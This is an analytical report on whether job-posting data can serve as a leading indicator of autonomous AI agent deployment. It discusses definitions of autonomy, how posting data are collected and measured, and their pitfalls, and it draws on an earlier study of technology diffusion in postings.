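# Hiring and Job-Posting Data as a Leading Indicator of Autonomous AI Deployment

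## Why hiring might announce the arrival of autonomous AI

Employers often need people to build, install or supervise a new technology before they can use it, so economists have long treated job postings as early evidence of where a technology is spreading. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now ask whether postings show, months ahead, when AI systems will begin to do real work without a person approving each action.

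Suppose an online retailer wants software to handle its refunds. At present a clerk reads the complaint, looks up the order, checks the returns policy and sends the money. In March the retailer advertises for an engineer to build a system that does all of this. The engineer starts in June, and the system begins paying refunds without human checks the following March, so anyone who read the advertisement had a year's notice. Refunds are a realistic example. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval as work that older, rule-based software handles badly because it involves judgement and exceptions.

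Whether enough real firms behave like this retailer is an empirical question. The answer depends heavily on what counts as the "arrival" of autonomous AI, and people who discuss AI in business use several terms for it that mean quite different things.

### Agents, adoption and deployment

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by calling tools and taking actions, without a person directing each step. Tools are outside functions that the system can operate, such as a search of an order database or a payment. OpenAI does not count simple chatbots as agents, because they do not control how a task proceeds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models, defines an agent more loosely, as any AI system with tools that let it act, even if a person approves every action. Anthropic acknowledges that there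 is no agreed definition. An employer who writes "AI agents" in a job advertisement may therefore be using either definition or neither.

Adoption is a much broader term that covers any use of a technology by a firm, from one employee's chatbot to a fully automated process. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put adoption among American businesses at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, based on a question about AI use "in any business function" over the previous two weeks. A shop owner who drafts advertising copy with a chatbot would answer yes, and so would our retailer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found workers using AI for their tasks in some firms that had not formally adopted it.

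Autonomous deployment means routine use of an AI system on real work, outside a trial, without a person approving each action. A firm usually gets there in stages. During a trial, the retailer runs its agent on old complaints, or on a handful of live ones, and compares its decisions with the clerks'. In supervised use, the agent works on the real queue, but a clerk approves each payment. In unsupervised use, the agent makes payments itself, and people check the records afterwards or step in when something goes wrong.

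*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) draws finer distinctions, with five levels named after the user's role, from operator at the lowest to observer at the highest. At the second-highest level, the user is an approver, whom the agent consults only when it fails, reaches a high-risk step or needs permission. Many refund systems would fit this level. Suppose the retailer lets its agent pay claims under $50 and sends larger ones to a clerk. Under the definition used here, only the small refunds count as autonomous deployment, which is untidy but probably accurate.

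Surveys often count people who are only considering autonomous AI together with those who have deployed it. When the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) asked 360 managers of business software about agents that need no human oversight, 15% said they were "considering, piloting, or deploying" them. Records of use better distinguish interest from deployment. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

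### Why forecasters want an early signal

Capability tests are the obvious alternative to hiring data, but although their results are improving quickly, they don't show when AI models will be deployed. Anthropic compared its own usage records with an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR, which gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted around 45 seconds, and the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic points out that the figures measure different things: METR's measures how difficult a task is for a person, and the other measures how long the software ran. Still, Anthropic concluded that users grant models less latitude than the models can handle.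 How long that gap lasts depends on budgets, trust and staff, which capability tests don't measure.

Official statistics have the opposite problem, since they describe use but arrive late. Even agencies that publish quickly can be slow to change what they ask. The U.S. Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and its article of 22 May 2026 included answers collected up to 3 May. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the United Kingdom's statistics agency, reported in July 2026 that about 35% of British businesses with ten or more employees used AI, up from about 12% in late 2023. However, its headline measure treats every reported use as equivalent, and the agency is still exploring how to measure agentic workflows, so a British series on agents will begin well after firms have started using them.

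Job postings appear daily and come straight from employers. In *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?*, Magrini (2025) argues that postings showed the growth of cybersecurity and green jobs well before official statistics did. Magrini writes for Lightcast, which collects and sells posting data, so the paper is partly promoting the company's product, but its reasoning is sound enough to be worth testing.

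### From decision to live operation

That reasoning assumes a chain of events. A manager decides to automate refunds and gets a budget. The firm posts a job and fills it. The new engineer builds and tests the agent, which then goes live, at first under supervision. Economists call a data series a leading indicator if it changes direction before the thing it tracks, a coincident indicator if it does so at the same time, and a lagging indicator if it does so afterwards. A job posting can be any of these, depending on which step produced it. The table continues the invented case.

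| Link in the chain | Date | Job the retailer might advertise | Timing against unsupervised use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and budget | January | None yet | No public trace |
| Posting and hire | March to June | Engineer to build the agent | Leads by about 12 months |
| Building and trial | June to October | Specialist to write and test refund rules | Leads by 5 to 9 months |
| Supervised use | November | Reviewer to approve the agent's refunds | Leads by 4 months |
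| Unsupervised use | Following March | Manager to monitor the agent's records | Coincides |
| Expansion | After March | Engineer to maintain the agent or extend it to exchanges | Lags |

A count of job postings that contain the words "AI agent" might combine those that precede a launch with those that follow it.

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Jobs*, gave the chain a formal basis. They start from the idea that AI adoption leaves "footprints" in hiring, and they model the AI services that a workplace gets for a given task as

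a = min(k, ℓ)

where k is the AI software and machinery that the workplace buys and ℓ is the number of in-house workers who program, run or maintain it, each in suitable units. The minimum does the work in this formula. A firm with ten units of software and staff for only four gets four units of service, and buying more software will not help. If the world is like this, firms cannot expand their use of AI without AI staff, and growth in AI postings is a fair proxy for growth in AI use. If firms can get the service with hardly any staff of their own, the proxy fails.

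The last step, from supervised to unsupervised use, defines autonomous deployment and poses a further difficulty because it may need no hiring at all. DeepL, a translation company that also sells an agent, describes a refund process that customers can configure to pause for human approval before the money goes out. Customers can remove the pause by changing a setting. Anthropic observed a similar shift among Claude Code users as they grew used to the tool. Newcomers let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. A job advertisement for an engineer may well precede such a change, but the interval depends on how quickly a manager comes to trust the agent, so there is little reason to expect it to be regular.

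### Where the chain breaks

A firm can buy autonomous AI as a finished product and may never post a relevant job. Salesforce, a large supplier of business software, advertises customer-service agents that can process refunds without human intervention, if the customer's permissions allow it. ONS found that free software and purchased external software were the most common ways of acquiring AI across British industries. Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, report that over half of the small and medium-sized British firms that answered a survey in early 2026 used AI, mostly through generic tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot. In such cases the supplier does the hiring, perhaps in another country and years earlier.

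A firm may instead retrain people it already employs. In the ONS figures for June 2026, around 40% of medium-sized and large businesses were building AI skills by training existing staff. About 2% of the smallest businesses were recruiting people with AI skills, rising to 10% of those with 250 or more employees. So for every large firm whose preparations for AI show up in job advertisements, several others are preparing without advertising for AI skills.

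When a firm hires a consultancy to build its AI agents, the related job postings may appear under the consultancy's name instead of the firm's. Hatton and Lowney, in *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, list KPMG and Accenture among the leading recruiters for agent skills, and note that these companies are building agents to sell as well as to use. One consultancy team may serve ten clients, and its postings don't identify any of them. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such outsourcing would make their measure understate AI use.

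Cancellation does the reverse, producing a posting without a deployment. The retailer advertises, and perhaps even hires, but then drops the project because the trial went badly or it lost its budget.

Evidence from Germany suggests that employers can plan to adopt AI without advertising more jobs. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) gave employers information about the automation of white-collar work, then tracked their plans and vacancies. The share planning to adopt AI rose by 9.4 percentage points from a baseline of about 71%. Their job advertising did not change over the next four months, and the confidence interval (−0.19 to +0.50 percentage points) excluded even moderate effects. Four months is short, and the plans concerned AI in general, so a slower response remains possible. The firms may also have adopted AI without needing new staff.

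### Four signals in the job market

Forecasters look for several different traces, and the chain gives each of them a different expected timing.

The most common hiring signal is a rise in postings that name the technology. Data providers count skill mentions, which are words or phrases in an advertisement, such as "AI agents", that they treat as demand for a skill. Hatton and Lowney find that engineers who build agents dominate these postings, so the postings should rise before deployment does. The signal's weakness is that it depends on how employers word their advertisements. Magrini warns that some employers use fashionable terms without a clear meaning. Others consider AI skills too ordinary to mention.

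New job titles are rarer and more specific. A forward-deployed engineer, for instance, is employed by a technology supplier but works inside customers' organisations to get the product running. According to LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*, postings for this role rose from about 300 to over 5,000 in a year. Suppliers need these engineers once customers have signed and are installing the product, so the title should appear later than general demand for agent skills, and closer to live use.

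Some job postings are tied to a place or a product. For example, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found a US posting for an "AI Autonomous Truck Test Driver". When a company seeks test drivers in a city where it runs no service, an observer can record a prediction that names the company, city and product, and check it later. Very few mentions of "AI agents" are specific enough to support such a prediction.

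The last signal is a drop in postings for the work that the technology does. If the agent pays refunds, the retailer needs fewer refund clerks. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that firms one standard deviation more exposed to agents had about 3% lower growth in job postings over the following nine months, after adjustment for industry and firm characteristics. However, exposure only estimates how much a technology could affect a firm, so an exposed firm may not be using agents.

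Theory does not even settle the direction of this signal. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the proportional change in a workplace's non-AI employment is

[−1 + (ε × ρ − 1) × π] × exposure

Exposure here is the share of the workplace's tasks that AI can now profitably do. The −1 is displacement, the work that people lose to the software. The rest of the bracket is an offsetting gain, which arises because AI cuts the cost of those tasks by a proportion π, the firm passes some of the saving on in its prices (ρ), and customers respond by buying more (ε). If ε × ρ is 2, the cost saving is 30% and exposure is 10%, the bracket comes to −0.7 and employment falls by 7%. With the same saving, ε × ρ would have to exceed about 4.3 for employment to rise. A fall is therefore more likely, but a firm with very price-sensitive customers could deploy agents and hire more people.

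The timing of a fall in hiring is also uncertain. A cautious retailer stops replacing clerks who leave once it expects the agent to work, which makes the fall a leading indicator. Another waits until the agent has run for six months, so its hiring falls after deployment. A third has no agent and cuts hiring because sales are poor.

### Lead time, hit rate and false alarms

To judge any of these signals, a forecaster has to state beforehand which event it should precede and by when. Lead time is the interval between the signal and the event. The hit rate is the share of signals followed by the predicted event within the stated period, and a false alarm is a signal that is not followed by the event in that period. Suppose ten firms each advertise for an engineer to build a refund agent, and the forecaster predicts that each firm will have an agent issuing refunds without supervision within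 twelve months. The outcomes below are invented.

| Firm | What happened after the posting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | Unsupervised refunds after 3, 5, 6, 8 and 11 months | Five hits |
| F | Unsupervised refunds after 16 months | False alarm |
| G | Supervised refunds after 9 months, and no further change | False alarm |
| H | Project cancelled | False alarm |
| I | Agent already live before the posting; the engineer maintains it | False alarm |
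| J | Firm is a consultancy and builds agents only for clients | False alarm |

The hit rate is 50% (five in ten), and the median lead time among the hits is six months. Both figures depend on the time limit and the event predicted, so a hit rate means very little without them. With a limit of eighteen months, firm F becomes a hit, the hit rate rises to 60% and the median lead time rises to seven months. If the forecaster had predicted only supervised use, firm G would also count as a hit.

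The usefulness of a 50% success rate depends on how often similar firms launch agents without posting such a job. If four of ten such firms bought a finished agent and had it paying refunds within the same twelve months, the chance of a launch would be 50% with a posting and 40% without one. That difference is hardly worth the trouble of collecting the data, and the postings would have preceded only five of the nine launches. If only one of the ten firms without a posting had launched, the same postings would have been a valuable signal, even with five false alarms. With long data series instead of ten cases, statisticians make the equivalent comparison by checking whether past postings improve a prediction of later use.

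## How job advertisements are turned into a measure of technology use

The data series that forecasters need in order to score a signal is built from millions of advertisements that employers wrote to attract applicants. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* describes postings as a measure of "recruitment marketing", which tracks real vacancies only imperfectly. To turn postings into a percentage, analysts make many decisions about what to collect, merge, label and count. Some of those decisions can make AI demand appear to rise even when it hasn't.

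### One advertisement's route into the data

Suppose that on 1 March our retailer advertises for the engineer who will build its refund agent. The advertisement goes up on the retailer's careers page, and three job boards copy it within a week. Lightcast finds such pages with spiders, programs that revisit a website and store every job they find. For sites that the spiders visit daily, Lightcast publishes a posting within 36 hours. A few postings arrive up to 14 days late, so counts for the most recent fortnight tend to be slightly low.

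The four copies should count as one job. Lightcast merges advertisements that have the same title, company and location if they appear within a 60-day window. It discards up to 80% of the advertisements it collects because they are duplicates. If the retailer still has no engineer in May and the advertisement appears on a new site, Lightcast counts a second posting because the window has closed. Lightcast gives the example of an employer that runs the same advertisement every day for a year on different sites, which would count as six postings. Jobs that are hard to fill, which presumably include building AI agents, can therefore count more times than jobs that fill quickly.

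Next, Lightcast strips "Ltd" from the retailer's name and matches the rest to a list of known companies, generally at the level of the parent. The posting is assigned the parent's industry code, so an AI engineer at a supermarket's banking arm may count as a retail hire. If a recruitment agency placed the advertisement, the retailer's name may not appear. Lightcast flags agency postings, and some studies drop them, including *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), which examines remote work and generative AI. Dropping them avoids counting agencies as users of the technology, but it also removes some real demand from the data.

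Lightcast then assigns an occupation using written rules, or a machine-learning model where no rule fits. It also records a location, but only the first city that the advertisement lists, which makes it harder to predict where a product will launch.

Skill extraction matters most for measuring technology use. The software scans the text for terms on Lightcast's skill list, including abbreviations and older names, and uses the neighbouring words to determine what each term means, such as whether "AWS" is Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. It gives each match a confidence score and discards weak matches. In an earlier version of its methodology, Lightcast reported an average of 13 skills per posting. "Agent" is hard for such software to interpret because the retailer's customer-service agents are people, and the advertisement may mention them and the AI agent in the same sentence.

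The last step is to count the advertisements. Lightcast's "newly posted" figure covers jobs that first appeared in a given month, while its "active" figure also includes older ones that are still open. New postings are more useful for forecasting because the active count also reflects earlier hiring decisions. The active count also depends on how long Lightcast keeps an advertisement that nobody has taken down. The current limit is 120 days; the earlier version of the rules set it at 60 days for a single advertisement.

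### Lightcast, Indeed and LinkUp

Two other large providers collect their data differently. Indeed Hiring Lab counts the postings visible to job seekers on Indeed's job site. LinkUp collects postings from employers' own websites rather than job boards, and covers 86,000 of these websites according to its *Job Market Data that Works*.

| | Lightcast | Indeed | LinkUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of advertisements | Job boards and company websites; over 220,000 current and past sources | Employers' direct posts, plus advertisements from company sites and recruitment software | Company websites only |
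| Reach | Over 165 countries | Sites in over 60 national markets | 86,000 companies in 195 countries |
| Treatment of duplicates | Merges matches within 60 days | Shows each job once | Avoids most copies by ignoring job boards |
| Typical count | New or active postings per month | Visible postings per day, averaged over a week or month; or new postings | Active openings, with daily updates |

LinkUp's marketing describes its data as free of duplicates and "job pollution". Ignoring job boards does remove a large source of copies, though an employer can also forget an old advertisement on its own site. But LinkUp misses a small dental practice that recruits only through a job board, while Indeed would catch it. However, Indeed removes duplicates to spare job seekers repeated results, and Hiring Lab acknowledges that accurate counting is not the main purpose. LinkUp's approach seems the safest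 for a forecast about one company, while Lightcast and Indeed are better for describing a whole labour market.

### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers usually reduce the tagged postings to one of three percentages:

posting share = postings that mention the technology ÷ all postings

firm share = firms with at least one such posting ÷ all firms with postings

intensity = an adopting firm's postings that mention the technology ÷ all of that firm's postings

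"Adopting" here means only that the firm has posted such a job. The invented data below cover five firms over two years.

| Firm | Year 1: mentions | Year 1: intensity | Year 2: mentions | Year 2: intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | 20 of 100 postings | 20% | 12 of 40 postings | 30% |
| Retailer | 4 of 200 | 2% | 6 of 200 | 3% |
| Bank | 0 of 150 | – | 3 of 150 | 2% |
| Dental practice | 0 of 10 | – | 1 of 10 | 10% |
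| Haulier | 0 of 40 | – | 0 of 100 | – |

The posting share falls from 4.8% (24 of 500) to 4.4% (22 of 500), while the firm share doubles from two firms in five to four in five. Intensity rises at both of the original adopters, but it falls from 8% (24 of 300) to 5.5% (22 of 400) when we pool all adopters' postings, because the bank, which has many postings and few mentions, has joined the group. Averaging the adopters' separate percentages instead gives about 11% in both years. Someone could therefore use the same five firms to illustrate either an AI hiring slump or the spread of AI through the economy.

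Most of the distortion comes from the software supplier, which cut its hiring by more than half, including its AI jobs. In a similar real case, Indeed's AI Tracker, which measures the share of postings that contain any of a set of AI keywords, fell after early 2022, when employers cut back on data and computer-science roles, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. The firm share is a better measure for a forecaster interested in use outside the technology industry, because it counts the retailer from its first AI posting, however few others it has.

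The firm share is sensitive to tagging errors because a single wrongly tagged posting can make a firm count as an adopter. If the software wrongly tags one posting in a thousand at random, a firm with 10 postings has a 1% chance of at least one false match, compared with 18% for a firm with 200.

Real figures differ as much as the invented ones. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, used Lightcast data on about a million US firms to find postings that required AI or machine-learning skills ("AI postings"). In 2025, 5.5% of firms had at least one. The share of postings that were AI postings was 1.6% for all firms and 8.6% for firms that had one between September 2023 and November 2025. The sample sizes imply that these two shares are averages over firms and months, so a firm with five postings counts as much as a firm with five thousand. The average for large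 firms was 2.5%, so the share of all US postings was probably above 1.6%.

The share of firms counted also depends on the length of the window, because a longer window gives every firm more chances to qualify. About 80,000 of the firms, or 7.6%, had an AI posting at some point in the whole period, compared with 5.5% in 2025 alone.

### What a mention of AI can mean

Even a correct match doesn't show what the employer meant. O'Kane, writing as Lightcast's director of research in *Using Online Labor Market Data to Measure AI Impact*, gives the example of a software engineer who builds a machine-learning model and a curriculum writer who uses ChatGPT for copy-editing. A broad list of AI skills matches both. The engineer's posting may appear months before a new system, whereas the writer's employer probably already has the tool. As Magrini warned, some postings also mention AI because it is fashionable,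 and those mentions may describe the company more than the job.

Indeed Hiring Lab tried to separate these meanings in a sample of several hundred thousand US postings from July 2024 to June 2025. The researchers searched for 591 keywords, from "deep learning" to "vibe coding", and extracted the words around each match. Software then grouped similar passages into 27 themes, which the researchers merged into five categories. Each posting went into the category that fitted it best.

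Building AI or using it directly ("core AI development and use") accounted for 52.1% of the postings. Another 13.6% concerned AI recruiting tools, such as a restaurant's automated text service for applicants. About 1% described software that matches lorry drivers with loads. Systems design and AI-powered services such as chatbots together made up roughly 8%. The remaining quarter had no clear theme and included slogans like "we are an AI-first company".

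The reasons postings mentioned AI varied widely by occupation. Recruiting tools accounted for 95% of the food-preparation postings that mentioned AI, and around 70% of the nursing and medical-technician postings that did. A rise in AI mentions in hospital postings could therefore reflect only a new way of handling applications. The healthcare figure may be somewhat too high, because merging themes also placed some mentions of patient care in the recruiting category.

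For forecasting, the study's main limitation is that its largest category combines building with using. The categories don't distinguish autonomous systems from chatbots either.

Despite this ambiguity, mentions contain some information about use. *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills* (2025) compared the share of 2024 postings with a generative-AI keyword against surveyed use across broad occupation groups and found a correlation of 0.72, though it cautions that postings may understate the level of use. *Organizational Technology Ladders* found a similarly close match between industries' postings and what executives told investors on earnings calls. Both comparisons support postings as a guide to where people use AI, but neither tests whether the postings came first.

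### Advertisements with no vacancy behind them

Some employers advertise jobs they do not plan to fill, at least not soon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *“Ghost” Job Postings* (2025), no official statistics exist on how common this is. Many published estimates come from firms that sell hiring services, including tools for verifying postings, and their methods are often hard to assess.

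*Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (Ng, 2024) gives an academic estimate of up to 21%. Ng collected about 269,000 English-language reviews of job interviews at 1,199 companies from Glassdoor. ChatGPT labelled some of them according to whether the job seemed real, and Ng trained a smaller language model on those labels to classify the rest. The estimate is therefore a share of interview reviews rather than of advertisements. Applicants who never heard back had no interview to review, and a careless interviewer can make a real job look fake. The 21% is best read as a sign that the problem is not negligible.

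Official data can also mislead. *Arizona senator warns 'ghost jobs' are warping labor data* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites 7.6 million US openings and 5.1 million hires in April 2026 as evidence that roughly one in three advertised positions went unfilled. The figures come from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which counts openings on the last business day of a month but hires across the whole month. The comparison therefore treats a job that was open on 30 April and filled in May as unfilled.

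The trend is more worrying. Revelio Labs' *Ghost Jobs* (2023) reports that US hires per posting fell from 0.75 in 2018 to below 0.5 in 2023. *More Applicants, Fewer Hires*, from the personnel software supplier BambooHR, shows that the hiring rate fell from 4.3% in 2022 to 2.8% in 2025 while monthly postings barely changed. Fake jobs need not be the reason. One person quoted in Maurer's *Ghost Jobs* (2024) suspects that many apparently fake postings are old advertisements that nobody deleted, and points out that some genuine jobs take a long time to fill or go to internal candidates.

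Empty postings inflate raw counts, but they distort the posting share only if they are more or less common among AI jobs than among other jobs. Suppose 100 of 5,000 postings mention AI, a share of 2%. If 20% of postings in both groups are empty, the true share is still 2%. If 40% of AI postings and 20% of the others are empty, the true share is about 1.5%. Ng found more signs of ghost jobs in specialised industries and larger firms, so the second case is plausible. A growing gap between the two rates would also bias the trend. An advertisement that stays up after the hire makes a fall in active postings appear late, while one that was never going to lead to a hire falsely signals hiring.

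Counting only new postings excludes some stale ones. Researchers can also check online professional profiles, which record when people start jobs, to see whether a posting led to a hire. Ontario may provide a more direct correction. Since January 2026, employers there with at least 25 staff have had to state in each public posting whether a vacancy exists, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Ontario employers need to know employment standards act updates*.

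### Boilerplate and machine-written text

Boilerplate can raise the share of postings that mention AI. The same Ontario reforms also require employers to disclose in job postings any use of AI to screen or select applicants. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the share of Ontario postings with AI-related terms rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026, and part of the increase came before the rule took effect, as employers prepared for it.

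Wilson (2026), in *Ontario*, reports that mentions of AI in the province's job postings increased in all 48 occupations that Indeed tracked, with a median rise of 18 percentage points. In the rest of Canada, the share of postings mentioning AI rose from 4% to 12%, partly because employers reused the same wording there. The average across a group of other advanced economies, including the United States and the United Kingdom, was 7% in May. There is no reason to think Ontario's cashiers and pharmacists suddenly tripled their use of AI. A simple keyword count would even include a statement that the employer does not use AI.

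Boilerplate of this kind distorts a series by raising its level, creating a trend, and making its turning point reflect a date in employment law. It also badly distorts intensity, because an employer that adds one standard sentence to every advertisement immediately goes from zero to 100%.

One correction is to sort mentions by context, as Hiring Lab did, and discard those about recruitment. Another, which O'Kane describes, is to divide AI skills into "generic" and "specific" and count a posting only if it contains a specific skill. This excludes most postings that mention AI only as a slogan, but it probably also excludes many for jobs that involve ordinary use of AI. In Hiring Lab's sample, nearly 74% of postings used the plain term "AI", and only 2% named ChatGPT.

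Employers also use AI to write the advertisements. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that language models wrote or modified 3–4% of the LinkedIn postings in its full sample. The share was nearly 10% for engineering and sales jobs at small companies, and 10–15% for certain roles at firms founded after 2015. The detection method estimated 0–2% for text from before ChatGPT, so the lowest estimates are not far above its error rate. The paper is nearly two years old, and the share is presumably higher now.

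These figures measure machine-written text, but not how many of the skills listed in it are spurious. An employer might ask a chatbot for an engineering advertisement and receive a plausible list of requirements, including AI, that nobody at the firm had considered. That would raise the level of AI mentions, and because machine-written advertisements spread at the same time as generative AI itself, it would also steepen the trend. There is no standard correction, but a rough check is whether the number of unrelated skills per posting rose over the same period, which would suggest padding.

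### Jobs that never appear online

Online job advertisements miss some vacancies, such as those that shops advertise with signs in their windows and those that builders fill with people they know. O'Kane notes that information-technology firms are very likely to advertise online and retailers less so. The Washington Employment Security Department compared older Lightcast data with JOLTS and found most industries within 3 percentage points of their official share, but construction under-represented. An OECD paper, *How well do online job postings match national sources*, compared Lightcast data with official vacancies in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found a considerably better match by region than by occupation or industry.

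Estimates of total coverage vary widely. Acemoglu and colleagues put it at 60–80% of all US vacancies, online and offline, for the years to 2018. Lightcast reports that its monthly count since 2013 has averaged 99.1% of the JOLTS figure. Even a total close to 100% doesn't show that coverage is complete, because repeated postings in one industry can offset missing jobs in another.

Online postings miss jobs that are only filled offline, which mostly affects the measured level of AI hiring. AI jobs are more likely than construction or catering jobs to be advertised online, so their share of postings overstates their share of all hiring. Researchers can correct for this by reweighting the postings to match official vacancy figures. If construction has 6% of official vacancies but only 3% of postings, each construction posting counts double. Reweighting can't show when unadvertised hires happened.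 If a start-up finds its first AI engineers through friends and advertises only for the next ten, it will seem to have started hiring them later than it did.

The trend becomes less reliable when the mix of online advertisers changes. If restaurants move their recruitment online, they add many postings that mention few AI skills, and the AI share falls even though no employer has changed its plans. Liu and Webber warn that this makes long-term comparisons difficult, and they restrict their study to data from after 2022. Data providers' coverage also changes. Acemoglu and colleagues worked with data from 40,000 websites, Liu and Webber cite more than 65,000 sources, and Lightcast now lists over 220,000, including defunct ones. Following the same firms over time removes much of the problem, but it leaves out new firms, which may be the earliest users.

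### Keyword lists that change

AI vocabulary changes quickly, so the skill lists used to identify AI jobs have to be updated. Stanford University's annual AI Index uses Lightcast data, and Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) explains that a posting counts if it lists at least one AI skill from a set that Lightcast updates each year. If a reader compares the 2023 figure from one edition of the Index with the 2025 figure from a later one, part of the difference may therefore come from a longer skill list rather than a change in hiring.

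The measured share of AI postings depends largely on the choice of list. Indeed's AI Tracker reached 4.2% of US postings at the end of 2025, well above the 1.6% in Liu and Webber's study. That study counted postings that required AI or machine learning as a skill, and it also differed in period and weighting. Because of this uncertainty, Acemoglu and colleagues report results under both a narrow and a broad definition. Under the narrow definition, the AI share of US postings rose from 0.1% to 0.6% by 2018.

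To prevent a sudden jump whenever the list grows, Lightcast reclassifies its entire history every four weeks. When it introduced the skill "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, for example, it also tagged older postings. This makes the series consistent, but it can still bias the trend. A list full of today's terms will find little in advertisements from 2015, even where employers wanted similar work under another name, so growth looks steeper than it was. (The opposite happens when employers stop naming a technology because everyone uses it.)

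Backfilling is most troublesome for tests of timing. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have looked up "Generative AI Agents" in Lightcast's data, because the skill was not yet on the list. Anyone who downloads the series today will find values for that month and may conclude that postings gave early warning. Indeed's past figures also changed after a new method of seasonal adjustment was introduced in November 2024, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *Job Postings Tracker*. Economists deal with the same problem in official statistics by saving every release and testing forecasts only on the figures available at the time. Without such an archive, a measured lead time may include months in which nobody could have seen the signal.

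## What job advertisements showed about earlier technologies

Forecasters can learn how much warning job postings give by studying earlier technologies whose history is known. Economists have traced computers, smartphones, machine learning and more than a thousand other technologies through job advertisements, some from the 1940s. Most of these studies describe how demand for a technology spread among employers. A few compared postings with later events, usually patents, rises in sales or gains in productivity. Hardly anyone has compared postings with the date firms began using the technology.

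### 1,286 technologies in 51 million postings

Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, drew their list of technologies from patents instead of choosing it by hand. They extracted 17 million two-word phrases from about three million US patents with application dates from 1976 to 2014. They dropped phrases that already occurred in everyday English before 1970, such as "equipment used", and phrases whose patents had attracted few citations, which left 36,563. Many of these did not describe technologies ("greenhouse gases", "account management"), so they looked up each phrase on Wikipedia and kept it if the page had section titles such as "applications" or "types" and none such as "symptoms" or "customer".

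The last filter required a burst of patenting. A technology "emerged" in the first year in which it reached 100 citation-weighted patents and then grew by at least 10% a year for five years. After all the filters, 1,899 phrases describing 1,286 technologies remained.

The team then searched roughly 200 million US postings from 2010 to 2019, supplied by the company now called Lightcast, and found the phrases in 51 million of them. They ignored the first and last 50 words of each advertisement, where employers tend to describe themselves. In a sample of 1,000 postings checked by hand, excluding these words raised the share of mentions that concerned the job itself from 80% to 91%. The same method would probably remove many of the disclosure statements that inflated Ontario's figures.

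New technologies started with highly educated workers and spread slowly beyond them. In the year a technology emerged, 57.1% of the jobs that mentioned it required a college degree, while 30.3% of Americans had one in 2015. The share of these jobs requiring a degree fell by 0.23 percentage points a year, to about 50% after 30 years. However, the researchers inferred these requirements from the share of people in each job's occupation who had degrees. The decline therefore shows the technology spreading to different occupations, and the measure would not detect an employer who stopped asking for a degree in the same occupation.

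Geographical spread was also slow. The researchers calculated the ratio of each area's share of a technology's postings to its share of all postings, and measured how much this ratio varied across 917 areas using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The coefficient is zero when every area has its proportionate share. For the most prominent technologies, it started at 5.58 and fell by 0.068 a year. At that rate, full spread would take 82 years. When the researchers used all the technologies and followed each phrase over time, they estimated 54 years.

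The data cover only ten years of postings, so the researchers pieced together a life cycle from technologies of different ages. A technology that emerged in 1980, for example, supplies data for the fourth decade, and one from 2005 supplies data for the first. This makes long projections unreliable. Comparing older technologies with newer ones suggests that the degree share would take about 118 years to reach the national average, while following each technology over time gives an estimate of 68 years. It is safe to conclude that the change is slow, but not that it takes a particular number of decades.

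Two features of the study limit its value for forecasting. It uses patents to date each technology's emergence, and its data don't show when anyone used the technology. By this measure self-driving cars emerged in 2007, and 18,641 postings mentioned autonomous vehicles in the 2010s, when driverless cars were still mostly in testing. The study also lists only technologies that gathered many patent citations, which excludes most failures, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate a false-alarm rate.

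### From building a technology to using it

Kalyani and colleagues also separated jobs that develop or produce a technology, such as designing graphics for a virtual-reality training system, from jobs that use it, such as selling cinema tickets on a tablet. They labelled a posting as a developer job if a phrase such as "to design" or "and develop" appeared within 15 words of the technology's name, and as a user job otherwise.

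Jobs that involved using a new technology spread across the country about two and a half times as fast as jobs developing it, which tended to stay in the cities where the technology began. As a technology aged, development jobs also made up a smaller share of the postings that mentioned it. This shift accounted for about a fifth of the fall in degree requirements.

The mix of jobs could therefore give a rough idea of how close a technology is to routine use. If nearly all the postings are for developers, routine use may still be a long way off. A posting for someone to operate the technology suggests that at least one employer has it running or soon will. Developer jobs are the better candidates for a leading indicator, since user jobs are more likely to coincide with use or follow it.

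Reading the clock is harder than it sounds, because keyword rules often mislabel jobs. When people checked 1,000 postings, the rules had correctly labelled 63.1% of developer jobs and 68.1% of user jobs. The remaining 31.9% of user jobs counted as developer jobs. These error rates imply that

measured developer share = 0.319 + (0.312 × true developer share)

where 0.312 is the difference between 0.631 and 0.319. If the true developer share fell from 80% to 20%, the measured share would fall only from 57% to 38%. A forecaster might take such a small change for noise. (The errors also mix the two groups, so the real difference in how fast they spread is probably larger than the published one.) Today's language models could presumably sort the postings more accurately.

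Autonomous AI might also not follow this pattern. Staff have to use the cinema's tablet, so that technology creates user jobs as it spreads, but an agent that pays refunds without supervision needs few human users. Its job postings could shift from developers to a few maintenance staff, without a large wave of user jobs to show that it had been deployed.
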